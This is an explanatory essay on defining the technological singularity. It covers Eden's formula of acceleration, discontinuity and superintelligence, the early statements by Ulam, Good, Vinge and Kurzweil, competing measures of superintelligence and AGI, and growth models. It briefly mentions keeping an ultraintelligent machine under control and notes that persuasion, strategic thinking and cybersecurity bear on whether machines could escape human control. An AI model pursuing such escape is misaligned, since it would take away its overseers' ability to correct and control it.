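# Defining the Technological Singularity: Superintelligence, Acceleration and Discontinuity

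## Where does the idea of a technological singularity come from, and who proposed the three-part definition?

A technological singularity is a supposed turning point in history that technology brings about, usually by producing minds more capable than those of today's humans. People who use the term generally expect change to speed up before that point, and life afterwards to be so different that present experience becomes a poor guide. They disagree about much else, including whether the new minds will be machines or enhanced humans, and whether the change will take a few hours or several decades. But in *The Singularity Controversy*, the computer scientist Amnon Eden (2016) found three characteristics in every careful account of a singularity due by the middle of this century: superintelligence (an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in virtually all domains), acceleration (growth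 of some quantity at an increasing rate) and discontinuity (a break of some kind, most often in human history). He wrote this as the equation singularity = acceleration + discontinuity + superintelligence.

The equation is a claim about what other people have written, so it helps to know what they wrote.

### The founding statements, 1958 to 2005

The word "singularity" entered discussions of technology through a memoir of the mathematician John von Neumann, who died in February 1957. His friend Stanisław Ulam, also a mathematician, wrote it for the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalls a conversation with him about the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in the way people live, which seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which people could no longer live as they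 do now. Ulam gives this conversation one sentence in a memoir of nearly fifty pages.

Later writers have relied heavily on Ulam's sentence about the singularity. Eden calls it von Neumann's "canonical definition" and says that von Neumann forecast the singularity's arrival, which is more than Ulam reported. Ulam quotes von Neumann directly a few lines earlier, on how the interests of humanity may change, but he puts no quotation marks around the sentence about the singularity and does not say who chose the word. Ulam (1957) told the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer that he had written the first draft in haste to meet a deadline, though he expected to have time for changes.

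In any case, Ulam's sentence lacks detail as a definition. He gives no measure of the accelerating progress, no date, and no cause beyond technology in general, and he does not mention thinking machines. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function behaves extremely irregularly. Ulam and von Neumann both knew that meaning, but Ulam offers no function, so the phrase can hardly be more than a metaphor.

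The British statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He called the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. In his earlier *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), the explosion begins once a machine is good enough to work on the design of a better one, with no requirement that it surpass people at everything else.

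Later writers have given separate names to the parts of this argument. *Human-level AI*, also called artificial general intelligence or AGI, is AI that matches humans across a wide range of intellectual tasks. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* illustrates this standard with a system that would compose ironic limericks, shop for the best deal on Halloween costumes and debate the role of religion in politics, at least as well as an average human. *Recursive self-improvement* is a process in which AI systems improve AI systems, which then make the next round of improvements. An *intelligence explosion* is a rapid rise in intelligence driven by this process.

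Machines could keep improving themselves without causing an intelligence explosion, though Good more or less treats the two as one. Suppose that each round of improvement takes a year and yields half the gain of the round before. The gains are then 1, ½, ¼ and so on, and their total never reaches 2, however many rounds follow. When Good writes that an explosion would "unquestionably" happen, he assumes that gains do not shrink like this. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) are more careful on this point in *Intelligence Explosion*. They consider separate evidence for two claims: that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, and that, given human-level AI, vastly superhuman AI would probably follow through an intelligence explosion.

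Good did not specify how far a machine must exceed human ability to "far surpass" it, by what measure, or how long the explosion would take. He did not call it a singularity, but his abstract contains an early hint of the idea that we cannot foresee the future beyond such machines. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but he wrote of the later ones, which machines would design, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

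Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, joined Ulam's word to Good's mechanism. He had used the word in a magazine article of 1983, in a passage that Singularity Weblog reproduces, where he compares the coming transition to the centre of a black hole. The fuller statement is an essay for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, claimed that within thirty years people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly after. He would be surprised, he added, if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four routes to it:

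- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent
- large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users
- interfaces so intimate that one may reasonably count the user as superhumanly intelligent
- biological improvement of the human intellect

He called the human routes *intelligence amplification* (IA) and thought IA was very likely an easier route than AI, because in humans the hardest development problems are already solved.

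Vinge wrote that von Neumann, in Ulam's account, still seemed to be thinking of normal progress. For Vinge, "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and without it people would get only a glut of technical riches. This is the nearest thing to a definition in any of the early texts. Yet some pages later, when he imagines hardware progress levelling off, Vinge refers to "the intellectual runaway which is the essence of the Singularity". The first essence is a kind of mind and the second is a kind of process. A single superhuman mind that could not build a better one would fit the first description but not the second. Vinge may have thought the difference unimportant, because he saw no reason why superhuman minds would not create still more intelligent ones, and do so faster. But that is a prediction, and anyone who doubts it needs to know which of the two meanings is intended.

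The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the term in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He describes a period in which technological change becomes so fast and so deep that it transforms human life irreversibly, and he dates the singularity to 2045. He bases the date on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. Sandberg explains its steps in *An overview of models of technological singularity*. Each stage of evolution produces methods that are used to create the next stage, so progress grows exponentially. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into it, and the rate of exponential growth itself rises. A particular method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, eventually exhausts its potential, but a new method then replaces it and growth continues.

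Kurzweil expects humans to merge with their technology, so the superhuman minds in his account are to a large extent our descendants. Vinge (2005) classed this account as a "soft takeoff", in which the transition takes years and people may never agree on when it began and ended. A smooth exponential curve has no feature that singles out 2045. Getting a date from the curve requires adding a threshold, and the definition then depends largely on which threshold is chosen.

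### How the three-part definition arose

By 2009 critics had written a good deal about the singularity, but Eden recalls that their objections did not settle much because it was unclear which arguments they were attacking. It was also unclear whether the singularity was an event or a period, whether the superhuman minds would be machines or posthumans, and whether there had been earlier singularities. Eden suspected that the notion might be incoherent. Sandberg had the same complaint, and listed nine meanings of the term in the literature, several of which he found in Vinge's essay alone.

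Eden, then at the University of Essex, set up a track on the subject at the European Conference on Computing and Philosophy, in Barcelona in July 2009 and again in Munich in October 2010. In the Munich call for papers, *Technological Singularity and Acceleration Studies*, Eden (2010) asked for a wide range of work, on the evidence for acceleration, the nature of an intelligence explosion and what lies beyond the singularity's "event horizon". He placed Alvin Toffler's *The Third Wave* (1980) alongside Good and Vinge, although it forecast social upheaval on the scale of the agricultural and industrial revolutions, a very different subject from Good's machine.

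The tracks led to a book. In *The Singularity Hypothesis*, their call for essays, Eden, Søraker and Moor asked for about 7,000 words in non-speculative language and said that they might also seek critical commentaries. Springer published the volume in 2012, though people often date it to 2013. Eden remembers it as having a short rebuttal after each essay, which is nearly right. The contents pages of Eden, Moor and colleagues, *Singularity Hypotheses*, list 21 rebuttals to 17 of the 19 essays that follow the introduction. Each side replied to the other. Robin Hanson, an economist, answers Muehlhauser and Salamon's case for an intelligence explosion, while Vinge and Kurzweil both answer an essay by Theodore Modis called "Why the Singularity Cannot Happen". The book was good material for anyone who wanted to know whether the two sides were talking about the same thing.

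The first version of the definition appears in the introduction to *Singularity Hypotheses*, where Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012) describe the singularity as "an event or phase that will radically change human civilization", and perhaps human nature, before the middle of the 21st century. They trace it to accelerating progress in disruptive technologies but do not mention superintelligence in this wording. A later critique, *Against the singularity hypothesis*, follows the 2012 text and lists three components: a quantity, its accelerated growth, and a resulting discontinuity in human history. These differ from the three components of Eden's 2016 formula, which is what "three-part definition" always means here.

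That formula appeared in a report for policy makers from the Sapience Project, a London think tank on whose board Eden sat. Eden explains in a footnote that he and his co-authors had already presented the singularity as the emergence of superintelligence, artificial or posthuman, so they took superintelligence to be implied and left it out of the earlier version. In the main text, he justifies naming it in 2016 by arguing that it underlies every singularity scenario, whether the new minds are machines or amplified humans.

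If the definition listed only acceleration and discontinuity, a third wave in Toffler's sense would probably qualify as a singularity, and the industrial revolution might too. Explicitly including superintelligence excludes both and brings the definition close to Vinge's remark about superhumanity.

Eden claims that the three characteristics uniquely describe "all careful expositions of a technological singularity occurring by the mid-21st century", despite the differences between them. "Uniquely" seems to mean that the combination fits these accounts and nothing else, though a page later Eden softens this to "seemingly unique". The plus signs don't indicate whether the characteristics must come in a particular order or whether one must cause another.

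Eden reports that careful accounts of the singularity share three characteristics, so a single careful account that lacked one of them would refute him. He gives no test of care, though he does set aside the plots of films such as *The Terminator*, which critics often attack in place of the serious hypotheses, and that seems fair. Without a test, a defender of the definition could call any counterexample careless, which would make the claim impossible to refute but also uninformative. The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson is a possible counterexample. According to Eden, Chaisson accepts acceleration and superintelligence but rejects discontinuity, because he sees no reason to think the next step is more important on a cosmic scale than earlier ones. Eden counts him as a critic of singularity hypotheses, but Chaisson's chapter, "A Singular Universe of Many Singularities", could also be read as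 a careful account of singularities that lacks one of the three characteristics.

The mid-21st-century date was part of the definition of the singularity in 2012. In 2016, the phrase "by the mid-21st century" only identifies which accounts Eden is generalising about, and the equation itself contains no date.

### What a definition has to do

A usable definition lets a reader tell whether the world, or a forecast, contains a singularity. Several heads of technology companies declared in 2026 that the singularity had begun, and nobody can check such a claim without first settling what would make it false.

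The definition also has to exclude some developments that changed history. Vinge compared the singularity with the printing press, agriculture, fire and the rise of humankind among the animals, and thought the last was perhaps the closest analogy. But a definition broad enough to include the printing press would mean little more than "important invention".

The definition also should not specify a cause. Vinge described four routes to what he considered a single event. If the definition required self-improving software, a world that biologists had filled with superhuman people would not count as a singularity, however completely it had broken with the past, and a factual dispute would become a verbal one. Recursive self-improvement may well be the most likely cause of a singularity, but that claim needs to be supported by argument.

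Dates raise a similar problem, and Good's 1965 paper shows why it is better to leave them out of a definition. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, but the error did not affect his definition of the machine, which did not include the date. Under the 2012 wording, if everything Vinge described happened in 2070 instead of by 2050, it would not count as a singularity.

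Good wrote in 1959 that the same explosion might lead to a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. Eden is less clear. After giving his formula, he calls "singularity" ambiguous because it stands either for one of the greatest threats to human existence (AI) or for humanity's "most magnificent transcendence" (IA). But if both scenarios share the three characteristics, as he has just argued, the word has one meaning and the scenarios differ in their causes and in how well they turn out.

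## What counts as superintelligence, and whose intelligence is meant?

Eden's formula excludes the industrial revolution by requiring superintelligence, so it can be no clearer than that term. The usual definitions all compare a mind with human beings. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, notes that a phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves at least three things unspecified: which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. The remark concerns definitions of AGI, but definitions of superintelligence leave the same things unspecified, along with how much better the mind has to be.

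### Scope and margin

Good's ultraintelligent machine has the widest scope, because it must far surpass every person in all intellectual activities. Read strictly, this definition excludes a machine that even one person can match in one activity. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, relaxes the requirement, defining a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". The fields he has in mind include social skills and wisdom as well as creative work in science. His 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as quoted in AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?*, describes an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in "virtually all domains of interest". This version doesn't mention the best human brains, so "human" could mean the average adult or the greatest living expert in each domain.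 Bostrom probably still had the experts in mind, but the difference is large. Chess programs could beat the average adult decades before they could beat the world champion.

The book also distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, and *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide, summarises them. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and improves as more of them join or they organise themselves better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, much as humans can do things other animals can't.

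The collective form does not fit easily with the 1998 paper, where Bostrom denies that companies or the scientific community are superintelligences. He argues that they are not intellects and that in many fields they do much worse than a single brain. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. If a collective can count as an intellect, only the second objection remains, and a company might qualify if it were as quick and versatile as its cleverest employee and also far more capable. Real companies fall well short of this. The reading-group guide gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from Target, an American retail chain. An employee can react as fast as any other person, but the organisation contributes only what it worked out beforehand.

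Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, makes finer distinctions. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. A machine that narrowly beat the best human at everything would therefore be AI+ but not superintelligent. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, quoted in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, set the threshold at 100 to 1,000 times the human level of general intelligence.

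*machine learning futures 6* (2016), a blog post about Bostrom's book, objects that he never defines intelligence itself. He may not need to for his own purposes, since one can establish that one athlete beats another in every event without a theory of athletic ability. But the objection matters once someone puts a number on how much more intelligent one system is than another, because there must be a quantity to measure.

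### What could "a thousand times more intelligent" mean?

Some scales only rank things, as finishing places in a race do. The Celsius scale also lets us compare differences, so the step from 10° to 20° equals the step from 20° to 30°. But 20° is not twice as hot as 10°, because zero is just the point where water freezes. Length has a real zero, so one thing can be a thousand times longer than another. Good's definition requires little more than a ranking for each activity. Chalmers needs comparable differences, since he compares the gap between machine and human with the gap between human and mouse, while Loosemore and Goertzel need a scale with a real zero.

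IQ scores can't define superintelligence. Psychologists set the average score of a reference population at 100 and, on most modern tests, one standard deviation at 15 points. A score of 130 therefore means that a person did better than about 98% of that population, not that they are 30% more intelligent than average, because 100 isn't a measured amount of intelligence. If scores followed the bell curve all the way out, the top scorer among eight billion people would have an IQ of about 195. An IQ of 300 would be a rank of one in roughly 10^40 people, but we couldn't infer from that rank what such a mind could do.

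Eden says that IQ becomes meaningless for minds that are orders of magnitude more intelligent than ours. He is right, but it becomes meaningless well before that point. He also suggests that a graph of average IQ might show a radical discontinuity when superintelligence emerges, which seems doubtful. If test-makers included the new minds in the reference population, the average would return to 100, because IQ scores are scaled to average 100 in that population. If they left them out, the line would rise to the highest score the test allows, which depends on the length of the test.

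There is no obvious way to define a tenfold gain in quality of thought. A thousandfold gain in speed is much easier to define, since it means doing a year's worth of human thinking in under nine hours. Workers are easy to count too, though the benefit of adding more depends on the task. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel find it only a bit sooner than one.

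Speed has the clearest multiplier, but not everyone counts it as intelligence. Chalmers treats the two as independent, so he does not count a pure gain in speed as a gain in intelligence. An exact software copy of an ordinary person, run a thousand times faster, is a good candidate for what Bostrom calls a speed superintelligence, but Chalmers would consider it exactly as intelligent as the person.

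Large multiples can also come from measuring something other than intelligence. *Against the singularity hypothesis* grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea, but asks for clarification of the claim that the intelligence of artificial agents has grown by a factor of 33 million in fifty years. Doubling every two years for fifty years gives almost exactly that factor, and two years is the doubling time the paper gives for computer hardware under Moore's law. The figure therefore seems to describe improvement in hardware, which can happen without the programs that run on it becoming more intelligent by the same factor.

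Chalmers's comparison with a mouse does not use multiples. A mouse could not solve an algebra problem however much time it had, so the comparison conveys a difference in what a mind can do at all, which is close to Bostrom's quality form of superintelligence. It is vivid, but it gives us no procedure for identifying superintelligence, because there is no agreed scale that covers both the gap between mouse and human and the gap between human and superintelligence.

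### A scale for every possible mind

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to construct such a scale. Their informal definition is that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turn this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent: a rule that takes everything the agent has observed and done so far and gives its next action, or the probability of each possible action.
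- μ is an environment: a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward, given the same history.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer program could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, a number between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer.
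- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the total. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

In one of their examples, someone tosses two coins and the player guesses the number of heads, keeping the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent agent notices after a while and changes its guess. This environment takes few bits to describe, so it has a relatively large weight.

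The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people expect 10 to follow 2, 4, 6, 8, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits those numbers and gives 58 next. Eden describes Kolmogorov complexity as measuring the difficulty of the problems an agent solves, but Legg and Hutter distinguish complexity from difficulty. For example, an extremely intricate environment that gives the full reward whatever the agent does is complex but easy.

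The formula gives specialists low scores. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, earns a high reward in one environment, which has a small weight, and almost nothing elsewhere. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very crude learner that keeps a table of its actions and usually repeats whichever has earned the most reward.

Nobody can calculate Υ, because nobody has a general method for calculating K. A search can find shorter and shorter programs with a given output, but proving that one is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those run for a very long time, and Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no general procedure can tell which programs will eventually stop. Testers can still approximate Υ. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) describes a test that would run an agent in a large sample of simulated environments and combine the results.

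Two further problems would remain even if K were computable. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that the score depends on the choice of reference computer and that simple environments dominate it. An agent's score depends almost completely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, even though almost all environments are more complex than that.

No agent can score above 1 on this formula, because the weights add up to no more than 1 and no expected reward exceeds 1. The best possible scorer is AIXI, a theoretical agent that always takes the action with the greatest expected reward and that no computer could run exactly. Nobody knows what a human would score, but if it were 0.01, nothing could be more than a hundred times as intelligent by this measure, and the thousandfold superiority at the upper end of Loosemore and Goertzel's range would be impossible. In *Defining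 and Explorting the Intelligence Space*, Rosenbloom (2023) defines superhuman intelligence as a closer approximation to an ideal than humans achieve. He also doubts that there is enough room between humans and the ideal for more than a few rounds of exponential improvement.

Counting failures can give the opposite impression. An agent that goes from 99% of the possible reward to 99.999% raises its score by about 1% and cuts its shortfall by a factor of a thousand. Anyone who claims that a mind is a thousand times more intelligent therefore has to say what they are measuring, because the factor depends heavily on that choice.

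### Thresholds proposed in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have recently tried to set testable thresholds. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It gives equal weight to ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a leading psychological model of human intelligence, and counts a score of 100% as AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories.

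*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) shows that the overall score for such a profile depends greatly on how it is averaged. With an arithmetic mean, strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. A geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes a root, so one very low score greatly reduces the result, and a harmonic mean reduces it further. Fourati calculates that GPT-5 scores 58% with the arithmetic mean, 16% with the geometric and 0% with the harmonic. The 16% depends on a convention. Any zero score makes a geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. Fourati also imagines a successor whose memory score rises to 30% with all other scores unchanged. On the published scores, its arithmetic mean would rise by three points and its geometric mean would rise above 50%.

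The AGI scale of Hendrycks and colleagues stops at 100%, so it can't measure superintelligence. But without the cap, a system that scored ten times the human level in mathematics and zero in the other nine equally weighted domains would average 100% and qualify as AGI.

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) gives superintelligence its own numerical test. Testers divide tasks into families and compare the system with groups of human experts or with the best existing automated systems. For each family, they subtract the comparison group's average score from the system's and divide the result by the standard error of the difference. In the paper's example, the system passes a family if it gets at least 2. It must pass every family to reach the top level.

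This tests whether the system is better than the experts, and only indirectly by how much. Suppose a system beats the experts by half a point on average, and the differences between tasks have a standard deviation of 10 points. With 100 tasks in the family the result is 0.5 and the system fails, but with 2,500 tasks the result is 2.5 and it passes. Good's "far surpass" must mean more than such a slight advantage. The top level also requires sustained acceleration in self-improvement, which would make one of Eden's characteristics part of another and would exclude a superhuman mind that did not improve itself.

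*From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines artificial superintelligence as superhuman ability across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest, measured against large groups of experts instead of individuals. A machine could outperform any one mathematician and still fall short of this standard. The paper uses Legg and Hutter's measure as a hypothetical continuum and says that it therefore does not need very precise thresholds. That is reasonable for a discussion of trends, but it leaves open when a system becomes superintelligent. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) also requires abilities beyond those of humans in virtually all domains, but adds that the system can potentially set its own goals. A system that only answered questions might lack this autonomy and still be far more intelligent than any human.

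Different thresholds give conflicting verdicts on the same AI systems. Aguilera Briones tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, using evidence from 2024 and 2025 and several families of definition. The claim passed only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under those based on a psychological profile or on the efficiency of learning new skills, and under Google DeepMind's scheme of levels. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions working alone, so the exact verdicts call for some caution, but the disagreement between the families is clear from what each one measures.

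### Superhuman mathematics and simple physical tasks

An AI system could surpass every living mathematician but be unable to clear a table. Superhuman ability in mathematics is no longer far-fetched. Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, told a summit held by the broadcaster NDTV that AI abilities are "spiky", and that in mathematics the models are "already in many ways superintelligent". As evidence, he said that OpenAI's internal models had taken a few hours to solve several problems that had been open for decades. He also said that AI can still fall short in aspects of common sense.

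Under Good's definition, a machine that surpassed us only in mathematics would not be ultraintelligent, because mathematics is just one intellectual activity among many. This is true whether or not clearing a table counts as intellectual.

If superintelligence means surpassing humans in "virtually all domains", whether the system qualifies depends on how one counts domains. If algebra, geometry, number theory and fifty other branches of mathematics are separate domains and everything physical is one, the system surpasses humans in 53 of 54 domains, which is virtually all of them. If mathematics is one domain and grasping, balancing, walking, pouring and driving are five more, the same system surpasses humans in one of six.

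The words "of interest" are no more precise, because people's interests vary. Turner thinks it matters more whether a system acquires the combination of skills it would need to operate strategically and independently, especially persuasion, strategic thinking and cybersecurity. That list is sensible for someone who wants to know whether machines could escape human control, but it omits clearing tables, which would be near the top for someone who wants to know whether machines could run an economy without people.

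Published scales treat physical ability differently. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that the ten-domain scheme leaves out six physical or sensory abilities. The longer psychological list from which the scheme draws includes touch, smell and bodily movement. The Kardashev-style scale requires near-maximal scores for embodiment. The table would not lower our system's score under the ten-domain scheme, but it would rule out superintelligence under the Kardashev-style scale.

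Bostrom's phrase "cognitive performance" suggests a way to decide which failures at physical tasks should count. A paralysed mathematician can't clear a table, but this doesn't make her less intelligent. If a system can't clear one either, we could give it a good robot body, or a person willing to follow its instructions, and see whether it can direct the job. If it can, it lacked only the physical means. If it tells the helper to put food in the cutlery drawer, the failure is cognitive and should count.

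A gap in a system's abilities might also close quickly. *Superintelligence 5* reports Bostrom's view that the different forms of superintelligence are good at different tasks but could ultimately lead to one another. By the same reasoning, if a system can't control a robot arm but could write a program to do so within a week, the gap lasts at most a week. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) defines its target entirely by this ability to adapt, as a system that can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do and can also adapt to useful tasks outside the human domain. It favors measuring how long adaptation takes over checking a list of skills. This avoids having to count domains, but the definition needs a time limit because, as Legg and Hutter observe, an agent without much intelligence may succeed in the very long run by trying a vast number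 of possible solutions.

It seems better to call the imagined system superhuman at mathematics than superintelligent. "Virtually" is most naturally read as allowing a few minor exceptions, and even brilliant mathematics can't substitute for wisdom, social skill and everything else on Bostrom's list. But any artificial mind will probably remain somewhat uneven. Rosenbloom wrote that the language models of 2023 exceeded individual humans in some kinds of generality but failed at things most people can do, and he called their generality "unhumanlike". A definition that required machines to have the same profile of abilities as humans, only higher, could keep excluding them long after they had overtaken us in most of what we do.

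### Artificial minds and amplified humans

In Eden's AI scenario, software passes human level, while in his IA scenario people become superintelligent by merging their biology with technology. David Pearce's *The Biointelligence Explosion* describes a version of the IA scenario in which people alter their own bodies and brains until they can experience states of consciousness that evolution could never have reached.

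Vinge's four routes do not divide as neatly, because in one of them large networks and their users together become a superintelligent mind that is partly human. Good defines superintelligence as a machine and Chalmers defines it as artificial intelligence, so neither definition can include an enhanced human, however able. Bostrom uses the broader word "intellect", and AISafety.info says that a sufficiently augmented human could be superintelligent. Only broad wording like Bostrom's can cover both of Eden's scenarios.

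If everyone receives the same cognitive enhancement, the best human minds improve too, and nobody far exceeds them. Superintelligence therefore has to be measured against unenhanced people, preferably those of a stated date. This hardly matters for AI, because a new machine doesn't change what humans can do unaided.

Accounts of the IA scenario also include benefits that are not intellectual. Eden lists unbounded memory and faster recall, but also an end to disease and ageing as obstacles to intelligent behaviour, and Pearce looks forward to a biology in which unpleasant experience is physically impossible. If people of ordinary ability became healthy, contented and very long-lived, human life would change greatly, but they would not be superintelligent. People who lived for centuries might learn much more than we do, but only that learning would count towards superintelligence.

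Amplified humans and AI systems are also likely to fall short of "virtually all domains" in different ways. A person with a memory implant would keep ordinary human abilities, but perfect recall alone would not make them far better than the best humans at science, persuasion or practical judgement. An AI system may be far better than the best humans at several of these and still lack abilities that every healthy adult has.

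The hardest cases are those in which a person and a machine work together. Users of Vinge's intimate interfaces, for example, are presumably superhuman only while connected. If the user only reads out the machine's results, the intellect is the machine's. If neither could do the work alone, the pair is a better candidate for superintelligence than either member. The pair would then have to meet the same standard as Bostrom's companies and far exceed the best unaided human in nearly every field, including those, like conversation, where passing messages back and forth slows it down.

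## What has to accelerate, and how fast?

Eden's equation includes acceleration but doesn't specify what accelerates. Writers on the singularity have proposed several quantities, and whether progress is accelerating can depend on which one is meant. Since 1970, the price of computing has kept falling very fast, while growth in world population and in United States productivity has slowed.

The shape of the growth curve also matters. Money in a savings account grows by a larger amount each year, but this is not usually called a singularity. Some growth formulas reach infinity on a definite date, including one that gave an infinite world population on 13 November 2026.

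### Quantities that people have measured

Intelligence is the obvious choice, since Good's argument was about intelligence, and *Against the singularity hypothesis* treats it as the quantity that is supposed to grow. But telling whether it is accelerating would require comparing the size of one gain with the next, and there is no agreed scale of intelligence for doing that.

The choice of scale can also make steady progress look like acceleration. Sandberg formalizes an idea from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. In this model, machine intelligence rises at a constant rate, but people notice differences near the human level much better than differences far below it. Machines therefore seem to make no progress for years and then rapidly pass the human range.

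Computing power per dollar has a much clearer unit. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, calculates that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2014. But computing is an input to intelligence and to the economy, and an input can grow much faster than the output.

Economic output, the total value of the goods and services people produce, is a broader measure. It reflects a technology only through its effects, which is an advantage if the claim is that technology will transform how people live. It also rises when the population grows.

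Some writers look for a quantity that covers the whole history of the universe. Chaisson uses energy rate density, the rate at which energy flows through a system per unit of mass, and finds that it has risen over time. Robert Aunger found a similar rise, and found that the gaps between major transitions in the control of energy have shrunk. But he also argued that the length of the transitions themselves has levelled off over the past century, which in his view rules out a technological singularity.

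The spacing of milestones is the most popular of these long-run measures and probably the weakest. Gerald Hawkins used five data points to propose an equation for "mindsteps", fundamental changes in how people see the world. Each interval is a quarter as long as the one before, so the dates converge on 2053. Theodore Modis collected a longer list of evolutionary turning points and fitted a logistic curve, which rises steeply and then flattens, with the present about halfway along. Kurzweil plotted the same data and concluded that the rate of major shifts doubles every decade. Because the data can support both conclusions, they do little to show which is right. Sandberg also points out that we know more about recent events, that they seem more dramatic to us, and that it is easy to pick the ones that fit.

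How fast science grows depends on what one counts. Under Rescher's law, which Sandberg cites, the number of first-rate findings rises only with the logarithm of investment. If investment grows exponentially, first-rate findings accumulate at a steady pace, while second-rate ones may grow as fast as investment.

### Absolute and relative growth

*Absolute growth* is the amount a quantity gains in a given time, and *relative growth* is that gain as a percentage of the quantity's starting size. *Against the singularity hypothesis* gives the example that going from 1 to 2 units is the same absolute growth as going from 2 to 3, but the same relative growth as going from 2 to 4.

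Exponential growth accelerates only in absolute terms. The amount added each year rises, while the percentage growth rate stays the same. At 10% a year, a quantity gains 10 when it starts the year at 100 and 20 when it starts at 200.

If acceleration in Eden's formula means absolute acceleration, where the amount added each year rises, the requirement is very weak. An economy that grows by 2% a year forever would meet it, though it would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. If Eden means relative acceleration, where the percentage growth rate itself rises, the requirement is much stronger, and even Moore's law, in its usual form of a doubling every two years, does not meet it. Chalmers models an intelligence explosion with exponential growth, which meets only the weaker requirement, while Solomonoff and Bostrom use faster curves that meet both.

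Researchers detect relative acceleration by plotting the logarithm of a quantity against time. Exponential growth then gives a straight line, and faster growth gives a line that curves upwards. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population, economic and financial indices*, Johansen and Sornette (2001) plotted world population and world output this way from the year 0. Both lines curve upwards, although the population line does so only until 1970. So for most of this period, both quantities accelerated in the strong sense.

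### The growth equation

A single equation covers the main cases:

dX/dt = gX^φ

Here X is the quantity, t is time, dX/dt is absolute growth, and g is a positive constant that sets the pace. The growth exponent φ determines how strongly absolute growth depends on X. Dividing both sides by X gives relative growth, gX^(φ−1). It falls as X grows if φ is below 1, stays constant if φ is 1, and rises if φ is above 1. Absolute growth rises in all three cases, provided φ is above 0.

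When X is a level of technology, φ is higher the more that better tools help people make still better ones, and lower the more that easy discoveries run out. *Against the singularity hypothesis* stresses the growing difficulty of discovery. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of eighteen, and chips kept improving on schedule only because companies put far more labour and capital into the work. If machines did the research, better machines could supply some of that extra effort. Whether φ would then be above 1 depends on how fast the effort grows compared with the difficulty.

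For φ above 1, X becomes infinite at a finite date. The derivation takes three steps.

1. Move everything containing X to one side: X^(−φ) dX = g dt.
2. Integrate from the starting value X₀ at time 0 and rearrange: 1/X^(φ−1) = 1/X₀^(φ−1) − (φ − 1)gt.
3. The right-hand side falls at a constant rate and reaches zero at time T = 1/[(φ − 1)gX₀^(φ−1)]. As it approaches zero, X must exceed every limit.

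T is the time until the finite-time singularity. When φ is 2, T equals 1 divided by the current relative growth rate, so the singularity is ten years away if that rate is 10% a year.

In the table, X starts at 1 and g is 0.1 a year. All four curves start growing at the same rate, and times are in years.

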